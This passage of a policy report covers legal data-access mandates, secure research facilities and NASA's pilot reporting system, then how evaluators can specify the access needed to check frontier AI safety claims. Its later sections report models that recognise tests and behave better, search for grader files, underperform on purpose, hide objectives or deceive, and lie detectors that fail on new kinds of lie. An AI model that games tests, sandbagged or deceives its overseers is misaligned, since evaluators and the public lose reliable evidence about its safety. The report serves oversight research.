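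In December 2022 Congress made the threat more immediate by cutting the limit from three years of obstruction to two. American officials have since begun to doubt how well the agreement works. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said new members of the PCAOB would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the board's chairman went to Shanghai to watch inspections, becoming the first PCAOB head to visit China (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026).

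### What the successful mandates had in common

These few well-known cases cannot show how much any one feature of a law helps get records released, but the mandates that succeeded differ from the others in fairly consistent ways.

| Mandate | Who can demand records | Deadline | What refusing costs | Who settles a dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK research gateway (2017) | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nobody | Patchy sharing |
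| US Evidence Act (2018) | Statistical agencies | Left to a later rule | Nothing | The executive branch | Slow progress |
| US inspectors general before 2016 | Each inspector general | None fixed | Little, until Congress used the budget | The executive branch's own lawyers | Years of delay |
| US inspectors general since 2016 | Each inspector general | "Timely" access | Trouble with Congress | Mainly Congress | Much stronger access, but the president can fire many of them |
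| GAO before 2017 | GAO | 20 days | A possible lawsuit | A court | GAO lost its test case |
| UK National Audit Office | Its head | All reasonable times | Public questioning | Mainly Parliament | Access is routine |
| US law on foreign audits (2020) | The PCAOB | Three years, later two | Companies lose their US listing | The PCAOB makes the finding | Access in 2022, now under scrutiny |

A law must name who holds the right of access, because otherwise nobody can complain of a refusal, but that isn't sufficient. GAO and the inspectors general both had rights that looked strong on paper. The Justice Department's inspector general lost because the department's own lawyers decided what the right covered, and GAO lost because the court ruled that its head could not bring the case. A law therefore also has to specify who settles disputes and ensure that the right-holder can take a case to them.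 It should also specify which other laws it overrides. The 1978 Act covered all records, but government lawyers still interpreted it to allow exceptions, and the 2016 wording leaves them very little room to do that.

The penalty has to affect someone who can change the decision. Fining accountants did not change the Chinese government's position, but threatening to shut some of the country's biggest companies out of American markets apparently did. The penalty can also be public embarrassment, which the NAO relies on because British officials answer to the same Parliament that receives its reports. Embarrassment works less well on an organization that does not depend on the legislature. An AI developer is more like a listed company, because it has customers and markets to lose. The later section on statutory rights covers how far current laws use the threat of such losses.

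Deadlines matter most for record holders who would rather delay than refuse. The 2020 law set a date by which China would face consequences if it kept obstructing. The Evidence Act required agencies to share but left the timing to a rule that still did not exist six years later, so agencies faced no consequences for delay. Even a requirement to be "timely" is weaker than a set number of days, because an agency can dispute what the word means.

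Legal mandates also need funding, both for the evaluators who use them and for the organizations that must share data. The PCAOB charges fees to companies and brokers, so it could afford to send 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks. Horowitz reported that inspectors general cost about $2.7 billion in 2015 and produced about $14 in recoveries and potential savings for every dollar spent. Much of that was savings that agencies had agreed were possible but might never make, though the offices clearly had the staff to use their access rights. Neither the Digital Economy Act nor the Evidence Act came with much new money for the departments that had to prepare the data. In the job-training example, a duty to share would not have given the data team anyone to clean its records. The economist might have received them on time and still been unable to match half the participants.

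## How intermediaries and secure research facilities got data released

A law can oblige a department to hand over its records, but officials may still fear what the recipient will do with them. An intermediary can ease that fear by holding the records, linking them, or releasing only what is safe. The economist studying the job-training scheme might then never receive a file, and would instead work in a secure research facility, a supervised workspace where approved researchers analyze sensitive data and take away only checked results. These facilities, which British officials call trusted research environments, are now common. DARE UK, a program that helps develop them, surveyed 63 organizations in 2025.

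### From application to results

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026. Like most such facilities in Britain, it follows the Five Safes, a set of principles from the early 2000s.

| Principle | Question | How the ONS answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will this researcher use the data properly? | It trains and accredits researchers |
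| Safe projects | Is the research ethical and useful to the public? | Reviewers approve each project |
| Safe settings | Could someone copy the data or look over the researcher's shoulder? | Researchers log in only from approved places |
| Safe data | Do the records name anyone? | Staff remove identifying details first |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Staff check results before they leave |

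The economist would start with a training course. According to SCADR's *ONS Safe Researcher Training (ONS-SRT)*, it covers data security, the penalties for breaking the rules, and how to make results safe to release. Meanwhile, the economist submits a proposal describing the aims, methods and data. The Office for National Statistics checks that the project is feasible, an ethics team assesses it, and the department that owns the records decides whether to approve it. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project. In the year to September 2026, the median project took 50 working days to get approval, and the median wait for data was another 17.

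The economist analyses the data on ONS computers. She can use a terminal in an ONS safe room or a secure booth elsewhere. She can also reach some datasets from an approved office or from home, but if a project uses several datasets, the access rules for the most restricted one apply to the whole project.

When the economist wants to take out a table of results, staff check whether it could reveal something about an individual. A table might show, for example, that the only participant over 60 in a small town earned £90,000. Under the Department for Education's *Statistical disclosure control policy for DfE data*, a researcher can take out a count below 10 only if they show that it is safe and the data owner agrees.

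Researchers can use machine learning in the facility, but they cannot export the models they train. A trained model can retain details of the records it learned from, and a checker cannot find them by reading its weights. The rule would hinder an AI evaluator who needed to export a fine-tuned model, though most evaluators could manage with scores and transcripts.

Facilities publish little about their breaches. In an undated guide, the ADRN, a network that used to arrange access to government data, reported many years of releasing research outputs "with very few problems" and called the remaining risk negligible, though it had an interest in saying so. Facilities adopt the Five Safes voluntarily and no single regulator enforces them, so outsiders have no common set of breach figures to compare.

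### Linking records without exposing names

The economist needs records from two departments, and neither wants to show the other its files. The SAIL Databank at Swansea University has handled this problem for Welsh health records since 2007. According to *A Profile of the SAIL Databank on the UK Secure Research Platform* (Jones, Ford and colleagues, 2019), each organization splits its file in two, sending the names to a trusted third party within the National Health Service (NHS) and everything else to SAIL.

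Suppose the economist's records went through the same process, and that one of the participants was a woman named Gwen Price.

| Sender | Recipient | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Third party | Row 17: Gwen Price, female, her date of birth and postcode |
| Department | Research facility | Row 17: joined the scheme in March 2023 |
| Tax authority | Third party | Row 502: Gwen Price, female, her date of birth and postcode |
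| Tax authority | Research facility | Row 502: earned £21,400 the following year |
| Third party | Research facility | Rows 17 and 502 are both person 8306114972 |

The facility can now see that person 8306114972 joined in March 2023 and later earned £21,400, but it never receives her name. The third party has her name but not her joining date or earnings. SAIL then encrypts the linking number so that the third party cannot recognize it, and encrypts it again for each project so that a researcher working on two studies cannot combine their data.

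The third party does learn that Price's name came from a job-training scheme. That is fairly harmless, but it would matter more if the list came from a prison or an addiction clinic.

Matching is harder when the files have no common identifier. Lyons, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *The SAIL databank*, tested SAIL's method on 18,540 social services records that lacked NHS numbers. Only 76% exactly matched the population register on first name, surname, sex, date of birth and postcode. The team then calculated how likely it was that each remaining pair of records belonged to the same person:

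odds after comparing a detail = odds before × (chance of agreement if it is the same person ÷ chance of agreement if it is not)

For example, suppose two records of the same person show the same surname 95% of the time. If 5% of the population is called Jones, a shared "Jones" multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 19. A shared surname that only one person in 10,000 has multiplies them by 9,500. Details that disagree reduce the odds. Accepting any match that was more likely than not to be correct raised the share of linked records to 95%, but also let in some false matches. Researchers can repeat an analysis without the weaker matches to see whether the answer changes. If the job-training department has reliable names, birth dates and postcodes, its lack of a usable identifier may be less serious than its data team fears.

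SAIL also had to persuade family doctors, who are responsible for keeping their patients' records confidential. Tempini and Leonelli (2018), in *Concealment and discovery*, studied the databank between 2015 and 2017. They found that it lets organizations choose how much control to keep. Some let an independent panel approve every use of their data, while others review each request themselves. Researchers work on a remote desktop that blocks copying, which allows SAIL to promise providers that their "data never leave the system". (Jones and colleagues mention rare exceptions, such as transfers to another accredited databank with the participants' consent.)

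The databank also hides the codes that identify individual doctors, to protect their reputations and prevent anyone from using the data to manage their performance. This removes one reason for doctors to refuse, but it also means that researchers cannot use SAIL to find a dangerous doctor.

SAIL supported 324 live projects in 2022–23, according to SAIL Databank's *SAIL Annual Report 2022-23* (2024). By 2024 it held linked family-doctor records for 86% of Welsh residents, according to *Creating a Research-Ready Data Asset version of primary care data for Wales*. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* used these records to compare people born just before and just after the cut-off birth date for a free shingles vaccine, and found that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The police took longer to join, and researchers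 had to negotiate a separate extract for each project until all four Welsh forces agreed to put their data into SAIL, with the first transfers expected in 2026, according to ADR UK's *All Wales Police data*.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that even with names removed, someone could combine enough details in the records to recognize a person, so SAIL also controls who sees the data and what they can take out.

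### Sending the code to the records

SAIL gathers copies of records in one place, which makes the databank a more valuable target. OpenSAFELY avoids this by leaving the records where they are. A team led by the University of Oxford built it in early 2020 with TPP and EMIS, two companies whose software stores most English family-doctor records. Those records cover about 58 million people.

A researcher using OpenSAFELY writes the analysis code using made-up records that have the same structure as the real ones. The platform then runs the finished code inside the data centers of the companies that store the real records, so the researcher never sees a patient's record. Trained checkers review the results and remove small counts before release. OpenSAFELY publishes the code and a log of every run, so outsiders can see which analyses each researcher ran.

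The first OpenSAFELY study examined the records of 17 million adults to find who was most likely to die of COVID-19, and the team released its results within weeks of starting work. Representatives of family doctors have backed OpenSAFELY. By contrast, in 2021 the government had to postpone a plan to copy patients' records from family doctors into a central database, after more than a million people opted out. The two systems could answer many of the same questions, so much of the opposition was probably to the copying rather than the research.

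The main drawback is that researchers cannot browse the records for oddities. A person reading patient files might notice that one clinic enters every unknown birth date as January 1, but code will reveal this only if the researcher thought to check for it.

OpenSAFELY's approach suits AI developers better than SAIL's. A model's weights cannot be split into harmless halves as Price's record can, and an intermediary that held copies of several companies' models would be a very attractive target for thieves. An evaluator could instead send test code to the developer's computers, an arrangement much like the "de facto white-box" access described earlier. But the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run the right code on the right model, a problem that hardware enclaves are meant to solve.

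### Slow approvals and slow checks

Researchers often complain about how long secure facilities take. *The current data sharing and linkage landscape across government*, part of the Office for Statistics Regulation's 2023 review, reports that some waited a year or more for access. Reviewers sent their questions a few at a time, and asked for details of statistical methods that researchers could not settle until they had seen the data. SAIL was much faster. Access took roughly three months from the request, and the review panel replied in 19 days on average. SAIL introduces applicants to an analyst who knows the data, and data owners approve some types of use in advance.

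In its 2024 follow-up, the Office for Statistics Regulation found no significant progress on communication with researchers. Some researchers also had a new complaint about output checks, which they said took longer than before and now required full reports instead of only the relevant sections. Reading a full report lets the data owner see its conclusions early, and a privacy check can then turn into a dispute about what the researcher is allowed to say.

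Bulletins from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) suggest how the delays grew. In one, the ONS gave 5 working days as the time for output checks, and restarted the count if staff had to ask a question. In another, apparently later, it asked researchers to allow at least 10 days and said the recent average was closer to 15. The ONS has since simplified the process, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

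In early 2025, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *How government can make more data available for research and statistics* urged facilities to publish median and 90th-percentile times for data access and output checks. The ONS's quarterly figures now include mean and median times for approval and data access, but not for output checks. The mean wait for data after approval is 33 working days, almost twice the median, so some projects wait far longer than the median alone would suggest.

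The Office for National Statistics had planned to move researchers from the Secure Research Service to a new platform, the Integrated Data Service. Its *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service* explains that it then stopped taking outside research applications on the new platform and decided to keep the old service indefinitely. In June 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* concluded that the regulator's 2024 recommendations on data sharing were still relevant.

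### Why pilots reported their mistakes to NASA

Secure facilities mainly protect the people described in the records. In American aviation, however, pilots were not disclosing their mistakes, so the people who supplied the information needed protection.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

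In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report near-misses and offered leniency to those who did. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA soon concluded that somebody else should receive the reports and turned to NASA, which knew aviation well but could not punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

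A pilot sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may call the pilot with questions. They then return the strip as proof that the pilot reported, remove identifying details from the report and add it to a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

The FAA cannot use these reports to punish the pilot. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension provided that the pilot:

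- reported to NASA within 10 days
- did not break the rule deliberately
- had no other violation in the past five years

Accidents and crimes are excluded, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

By the mid-2020s NASA had received about two million reports, and it says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The FAA's own program had also promised leniency, so having NASA receive the reports instead probably mattered. But the FAA ran that program for less than a year, so the comparison is rough. The reports also cannot show how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose what to report and have more reason to report when they fear a penalty.

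The system keeps learning separate from punishment. The FAA can still investigate, inspect and penalize, but it has to find its own evidence. This works especially well for honest mistakes, because the person who made the mistake often knows the most about it, and a penalty would mainly teach them to keep quiet.

AI companies could use something similar for near-misses during testing, with an independent body collecting reports from engineers and warning other companies. But the FAA's promise binds only the FAA, and an engineer at OpenAI who is worried about being fired would need protection from their employer as well as from a regulator. People can also report only what they notice. Nobody could have reported the break-ins by Anthropic's models in April, because nobody knew about them until July.

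### When the company controls the intermediary's data

Social Science One was meant to be an intermediary between academics and Facebook. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded it in 2018, shortly after the news that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Under their plan, a small group of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements and learn what data the company had. Other researchers would then apply to use that data. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no right to approve the results.

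The plan gave researchers a good deal of freedom to publish, but Facebook struggled to produce the data in a way it considered safe and lawful. By August 2019 the foundations were threatening to withdraw. That December the project's leaders and European advisers complained publicly about endless delays and doubted that the model could work.

In February 2020 Facebook released figures on 38 million web links shared on the site. It added random noise to the numbers to protect users' privacy, which made small effects harder to detect. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published. The company admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it had not estimated. Researchers had spent more than a year working with the flawed figures.

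Facebook apologized, and there is no good evidence that it omitted the users on purpose. But the error shows that an intermediary can guarantee little if it never sees the original records. SAIL checks the quality of the files it receives and can query the provider, whereas Social Science One had to rely on Facebook's summary. An outsider found the mistake only because he had something to compare the summary with.

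The next big collaboration gave academics closer access to the data. For the 2020 American election, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a team that designed experiments with Facebook's own researchers. With users' consent, they changed what thousands of people saw. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm, for example, while others saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. The first four papers appeared in July 2023 in *Science* and *Nature*. The changes affected what people saw and, in some cases, how long they spent on the site, but had no detectable effect on political polarization over three months.

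Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and ethical, but wrote in *Science* that the project had "independence by permission" and should not be a model for future work. Facebook's parent company, Meta, employed the people who handled the raw data. They knew far better than the academics what data existed, and the academics could not ask for datasets they did not know about.

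In their defense, the academics cited the protections they had negotiated. They took no payment from Meta, published their planned analyses in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but could not block a finding just because it disliked it. These protections are a strong answer to the suspicion that Meta suppressed results, but a weaker one to Wagner's concern about how much Meta controlled before there were any results.

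In 2024 another group of researchers pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, so the experiment had compared the time-ordered feed with an unusual version of the normal one. The original team replied that their paper had warned that results might differ at other times. Both points are fair, but readers needed to know how Meta was changing its algorithm during the test, and Meta knew that best.

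Companies can also withdraw access they have granted. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers had used to follow public posts. Some platforms are now legally required to give researchers data, as a later section describes.

### What an intermediary can and cannot fix

Intermediaries are best at dealing with the practical reasons for refusing access. *Using Administrative Data for Research and Evidence-Based Policy*, by Cole, Dhaliwal and colleagues, notes that most of the cost comes at the start and cites an estimate that preparing a dataset takes 15 to 60 person-days. If 30 projects use the same file, even 60 days comes to only two per project. Legal work can be shared in the same way. When European data protection law changed in 2018, SAIL paid for a senior lawyer's opinion and used it to answer questions from every organization that supplied data.

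| Reason for refusing | What a good intermediary does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal uncertainty | Reuses a legal route that lawyers have already approved | Some laws still forbid sharing |
| Blame without credit | Makes a leak less likely | The holder still gets little of the benefit |
| Cost and staff time | Prepares the data once for many projects | Someone has to pay at the start |
| Poor data quality | Finds and documents faults | It cannot recover missing information |
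| Fear of misinterpretation | Provides analysts who know the data | Researchers can still be wrong |
| Fear of unwelcome findings | Can hide the names of individuals | The organization's own results can still embarrass it |
| Loss of control | Lets the holder limit how others use the data | The holder can use those limits to block a study |
| Distrust of the requester | Trains, checks and monitors researchers | The holder has to trust the intermediary |

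Data owners can keep considerable control over records they place in a secure facility. The Office for National Statistics says owners can restrict or end the use of their records in its facility, so a department can put its data there and still refuse an economist access.

For AI developers, having evaluators work on the company's own computers reduces the risk of theft, and accrediting evaluators would help with doubts about their security. Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a checker can compare a table with a threshold of 10, but no such number determines whether a sentence in an audit would help a rival. Somebody has to judge, and if that person works for the developer, the developer could use the check as a veto. An independent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement could decide instead, although developers would have to trust that person with the secret.

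Fear of unwelcome findings would be the hardest obstacle to remove. SAIL can hide one doctor among thousands, and NASA can describe a pilot's mistake without naming the pilot. But there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. An anonymous report would also be little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular model.

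## How to specify the model access a safety claim needs

An evaluator can make a request for model access specific by starting from the safety claim and asking for the least access that could show it to be false. A request for "deep access" is too vague, and there is no agreed standard to fall back on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on how outside assessments should work and calls the depth of access a central difficulty. A specific request gives officials something they can assess. For example, if an economist asks a government department for each participant's joining date and later earnings, rather than for "its data", the data team can estimate the work and the lawyer can look for a legal power to share the records.

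### From the claim to the access

If a developer says its model can find flaws in software, an evaluator can confirm it with a few examples, which requires only black-box access. It is much harder to confirm that a model cannot or will not do something, because a clean test result has several possible explanations. The evaluator should list every way the claim could be false even though the tests come out clean, then ask for the access needed to detect each one.

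| Why a false claim might pass the tests | Least access that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Filters blocked the model's answers | A version with the filters off |
| Safety training taught the model to refuse | A "helpful-only" version, without that training |
| The evaluator prompted the model badly | More time, and the developer's own prompts and tools |
| The model underperformed on purpose | Raw chain of thought and fine-tuning |
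| The model recognized the test | The ability to edit its reasoning or activations |
| The behavior appeared in training, then went out of sight | Earlier checkpoints |
| The developer tested one model and sells another | A way to compare the two |

Most claims need only some of these rows, and the developer can dispute the request one row at a time.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) draw a similar line in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They consider behavioral tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides a bad property throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that never had it.

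Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a 10% chance a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass the tests 99% of the time, and a deceptive one that can imitate an honest one would pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance of deception is still about 9.6%. If deeper access meant that only 30% of deceptive models passed, a pass would cut the chance to about 3%. Extra access is worth requesting when it makes a bad model much less likely to pass.

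### Granting some operations and not others

Structured access lets a developer grant only part of the list. The evaluator uses the model through an interface that permits specified operations, while the weights stay with the developer. Toby Shevlane proposed such arrangements in 2022, and in 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what researchers would need from them. According to a summary by Hurel and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager distinguished sampling (getting outputs), inspection (reading a model's internals), fine-tuning and modification, because each has different security implications. They also found little clarity about which functions would be most useful to researchers.

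Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) later pointed out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the questions in a private test set could train its next model to answer them, which would make the test useless.

Much of the argument for going beyond sampling comes from Casper and colleagues. Evaluators who can only prompt a model can miss hidden triggers, and because they choose which inputs to try, their results partly reflect their own guesses. They can also mistake the cause of a behavior. For example, an evaluator might notice that a model refuses questions about dangerous viruses and conclude that it recognizes the danger. If the model is really reacting to the word "virus", it will answer a question that avoids the word.

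Later experiments give this argument some support. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. It also cites a comparison in which deception detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that didn't use them.

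### Two scales for describing access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer explains | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompt several versions, including helpful-only ones, with filters on or off; read the chain of thought | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
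| AL2 | Fine-tune the model, see token probabilities and filter responses, change how the model picks its words | Internal test methods in detail, tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Read and change activations, fine-tune toward any objective, examine the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

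AL1 should reveal obvious dangers. AL2 gives more reliable estimates of what the model can do at its best, and AL3 probably gives the most accurate ones. Charnock and colleagues believe that the levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice and that developers could already offer AL2 safely. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model.

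An agreement should still name each operation, because people use the labels differently. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought in AL2. An evaluator who agreed to "AL1" might therefore learn only after signing that it did not include the raw chain of thought.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions about a company. Their cost estimates are very rough.

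| Level | Duration and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some documents | Three weeks of testing found no reliable help with new cyberattacks | Hard-to-elicit abilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, logs, safety documents, interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
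| AAL-3 | Years; white-box access to every model, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company obeyed a limit on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

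Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator with AL3 access to a company's main chatbot might correctly find it safe and still know nothing about an internal model with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk.

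### Models that recognize a test

Some models now detect that they are being tested and then behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during testing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume test awareness affects every black-box result.

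In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the o3 model's reasoning, which an evaluator with read-only access could not have done. When the researchers removed passages suggesting that o3 might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' reasoning. That written reasoning may leave out some of what a model has noticed. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning showed awareness of the test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read the model's activations found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time.

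Apollo therefore asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants a version whose activations the developer has changed so that it treats a test as real. It proposes parity: outside evaluators should get any kind of access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. Parity is useful in a negotiation because a developer that used activations in its own safety tests will find it hard to argue that outside evaluators don't need them. Apollo runs such evaluations and would benefit from the access, but the experiments support its main point.

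The case for access to earlier checkpoints is more speculative. Apollo Research worries in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that a model might openly reason about gaming its training at one stage and hide that reasoning by the end. Apollo is very uncertain whether this happens, but thinks the possibility justifies checking. The developer could run the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and return the transcripts. Letting the evaluator query the checkpoints directly would be better, because the evaluator could follow up on anything odd. Either could happen during training, without delaying the release.

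Apollo also wants evaluators to examine samples of training data and a log of the problems staff noticed and what they did about them. If staff see alarming reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking reasoning, they may teach it to hide the problem instead of fixing it. Evaluators could not tell from the final model how often staff had done this.

Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as transcripts, from secrets that fit in a sentence, such as a training trick. A developer can protect bulk data by limiting downloads, but has to rely mainly on a confidentiality agreement to protect a training trick. It can reduce the risk by starting with access to an old training run, or to only the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently.

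### When less access is enough

Goyal and colleagues measured how much three kinds of audit benefit from extra access. They trained small neural networks to perform the audits, and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model it could access.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for it. More queries usually reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while access to the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The difference in treatment can be estimated from a model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needed more of them.

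Another task was to detect a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the internals helped substantially, because it is harder to fake every layer convincingly than to give a false answer.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The score here is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

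| What the detector had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |
| Maximum data and access, same type of lie | 0.99 |
| Maximum data and access, new types of lie | 0.67 |

For three of the four models, nearly all the benefit came from the single layer closest to the output. Thousands of transcripts almost made up for having no internal access. But even the best detectors did badly on types of lie they had not been trained on, and for two of the models they did no better than chance on one type. White-box access is therefore not enough to determine whether a model is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu likewise think that methods for reading a model's internals are necessary for such claims but not yet good enough.

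These results also qualify Charnock and colleagues' view that one kind of access cannot replace another. More queries can sometimes compensate for less access, but only if the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The figures are a poor guide to how a frontier model would score, because two of the tasks used tiny models and the detectors in the third were trained on models instructed to lie.

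Apollo's argument is specifically about deception and loss of control. It gives an auditor who is checking for bias, or confirming that a model can write working code, little reason to ask for activations.

### "This model gives no serious help with a biological weapon"

Before anyone can check this claim, the developer has to say who the model might help and what the comparison is. A better version would be that the model does not raise the share of biology graduates who complete a harmless stand-in task by more than 15 percentage points, compared with graduates who use only the internet.

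The developer also has to say why the claim is true. If the reason is that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator should test the model with its safeguards removed. If the reason is that safeguards block the ability, the evaluator needs the product as sold and details of its filters. The specification below covers both cases.

The cheapest useful test is to ask the helpful-only version expert questions. If it does badly even after fine-tuning, the evaluator can probably stop there. If it does well and the developer still claims it would not help in practice, the evaluator needs a trial with people. Suppose 10% of graduates complete the task using the internet alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, the trial needs about 100 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 15% requires nearly 700 in each, so the choice of threshold largely determines the trial's cost.

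The time and staff figures here and in the next example are rough estimates, apart from the 20 business days.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model access | The release version with filters on and off; a helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; fine-tuning on the evaluator's examples |
| Information | Biology topics in the training data or removed from it; system prompt and tools; filter design and error rates; internal test methods and results |
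| Time | 20 business days for expert questions and attempts to get past the safeguards; about three more months if a trial is necessary |
| Evaluator's staff | Two biosecurity specialists, two engineers and a statistician |
| Developer's staff | One liaison, and an engineer on call |
| What the developer can refuse | Weights, activations, earlier checkpoints, full training data, training methods, records of unrelated decisions |
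| Security controls | Background checks on testers; a sealed environment for fine-tuning; a fixed testing period; secure storage of transcripts; a deadline in hours for reporting dangerous findings |

This is close to AL2. A developer that does not want outsiders to fine-tune the model could do it in-house and have outsiders review the work, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The evaluator can skip fine-tuning if the claim covers only the product as sold and customers cannot fine-tune it.

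The security controls come from the list by Hurel and colleagues, who match technical, procedural and contractual measures to each risk. The transcripts are the main danger here, because a helpful-only model might write something hazardous. The evaluator never holds the weights, so the contract can include fewer measures against theft.

The developer can refuse access to the model's activations without weakening the evaluation, unless there are signs that the model is performing below its ability. For example, if a small amount of fine-tuning improves the model's answers far more than the new examples could explain, the evaluator should be able to request activations again.

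### "This model would not deceive its overseers"

No amount of access can verify this claim, because it is a prediction about every situation the model will ever meet. The developer could instead claim that the model knowingly misreports its actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 coding and research tasks like those it does inside the company, even when it believes the task is real.

To support that rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks without deception. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day could still deceive someone 1,000 times a day. The evaluator also learns little from the 3,000 tasks if the model recognized them as tests, so this claim needs much deeper access than the one about biology.

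| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model access | Raw chain of thought and the ability to edit it; fine-tuning; versions with fewer safeguards; activations; a version steered to treat tests as real; checkpoints from several stages of training |
| Information | Samples of training tasks and how the developer scored them; a log of problems and fixes during training; internal test transcripts; records of real tasks, without customers' names |
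| Time | Several months, starting during training |
| Evaluator's staff | Two specialists in reading activations, three engineers, and someone who has trained large models |
| Developer's staff | A liaison, and part of the time of an engineer from the training team |
| What the developer can refuse | A copy of the weights, bulk training data, chip and data center details, product plans, customers' identities |
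| Security controls | An environment that blocks exports; separate approval for each sensitive item; hardware security keys; logins that expire automatically; session logs; a ban on saving outputs to train another model |

The evaluator reads activations through the developer's system, in the "de facto white-box" arrangement described earlier. The evaluator could start with the layer closest to the output, because it provided most of the benefit in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, and request other layers if the results are unclear. The developer can start by sharing training records from an older model while both sides learn how to do the work.

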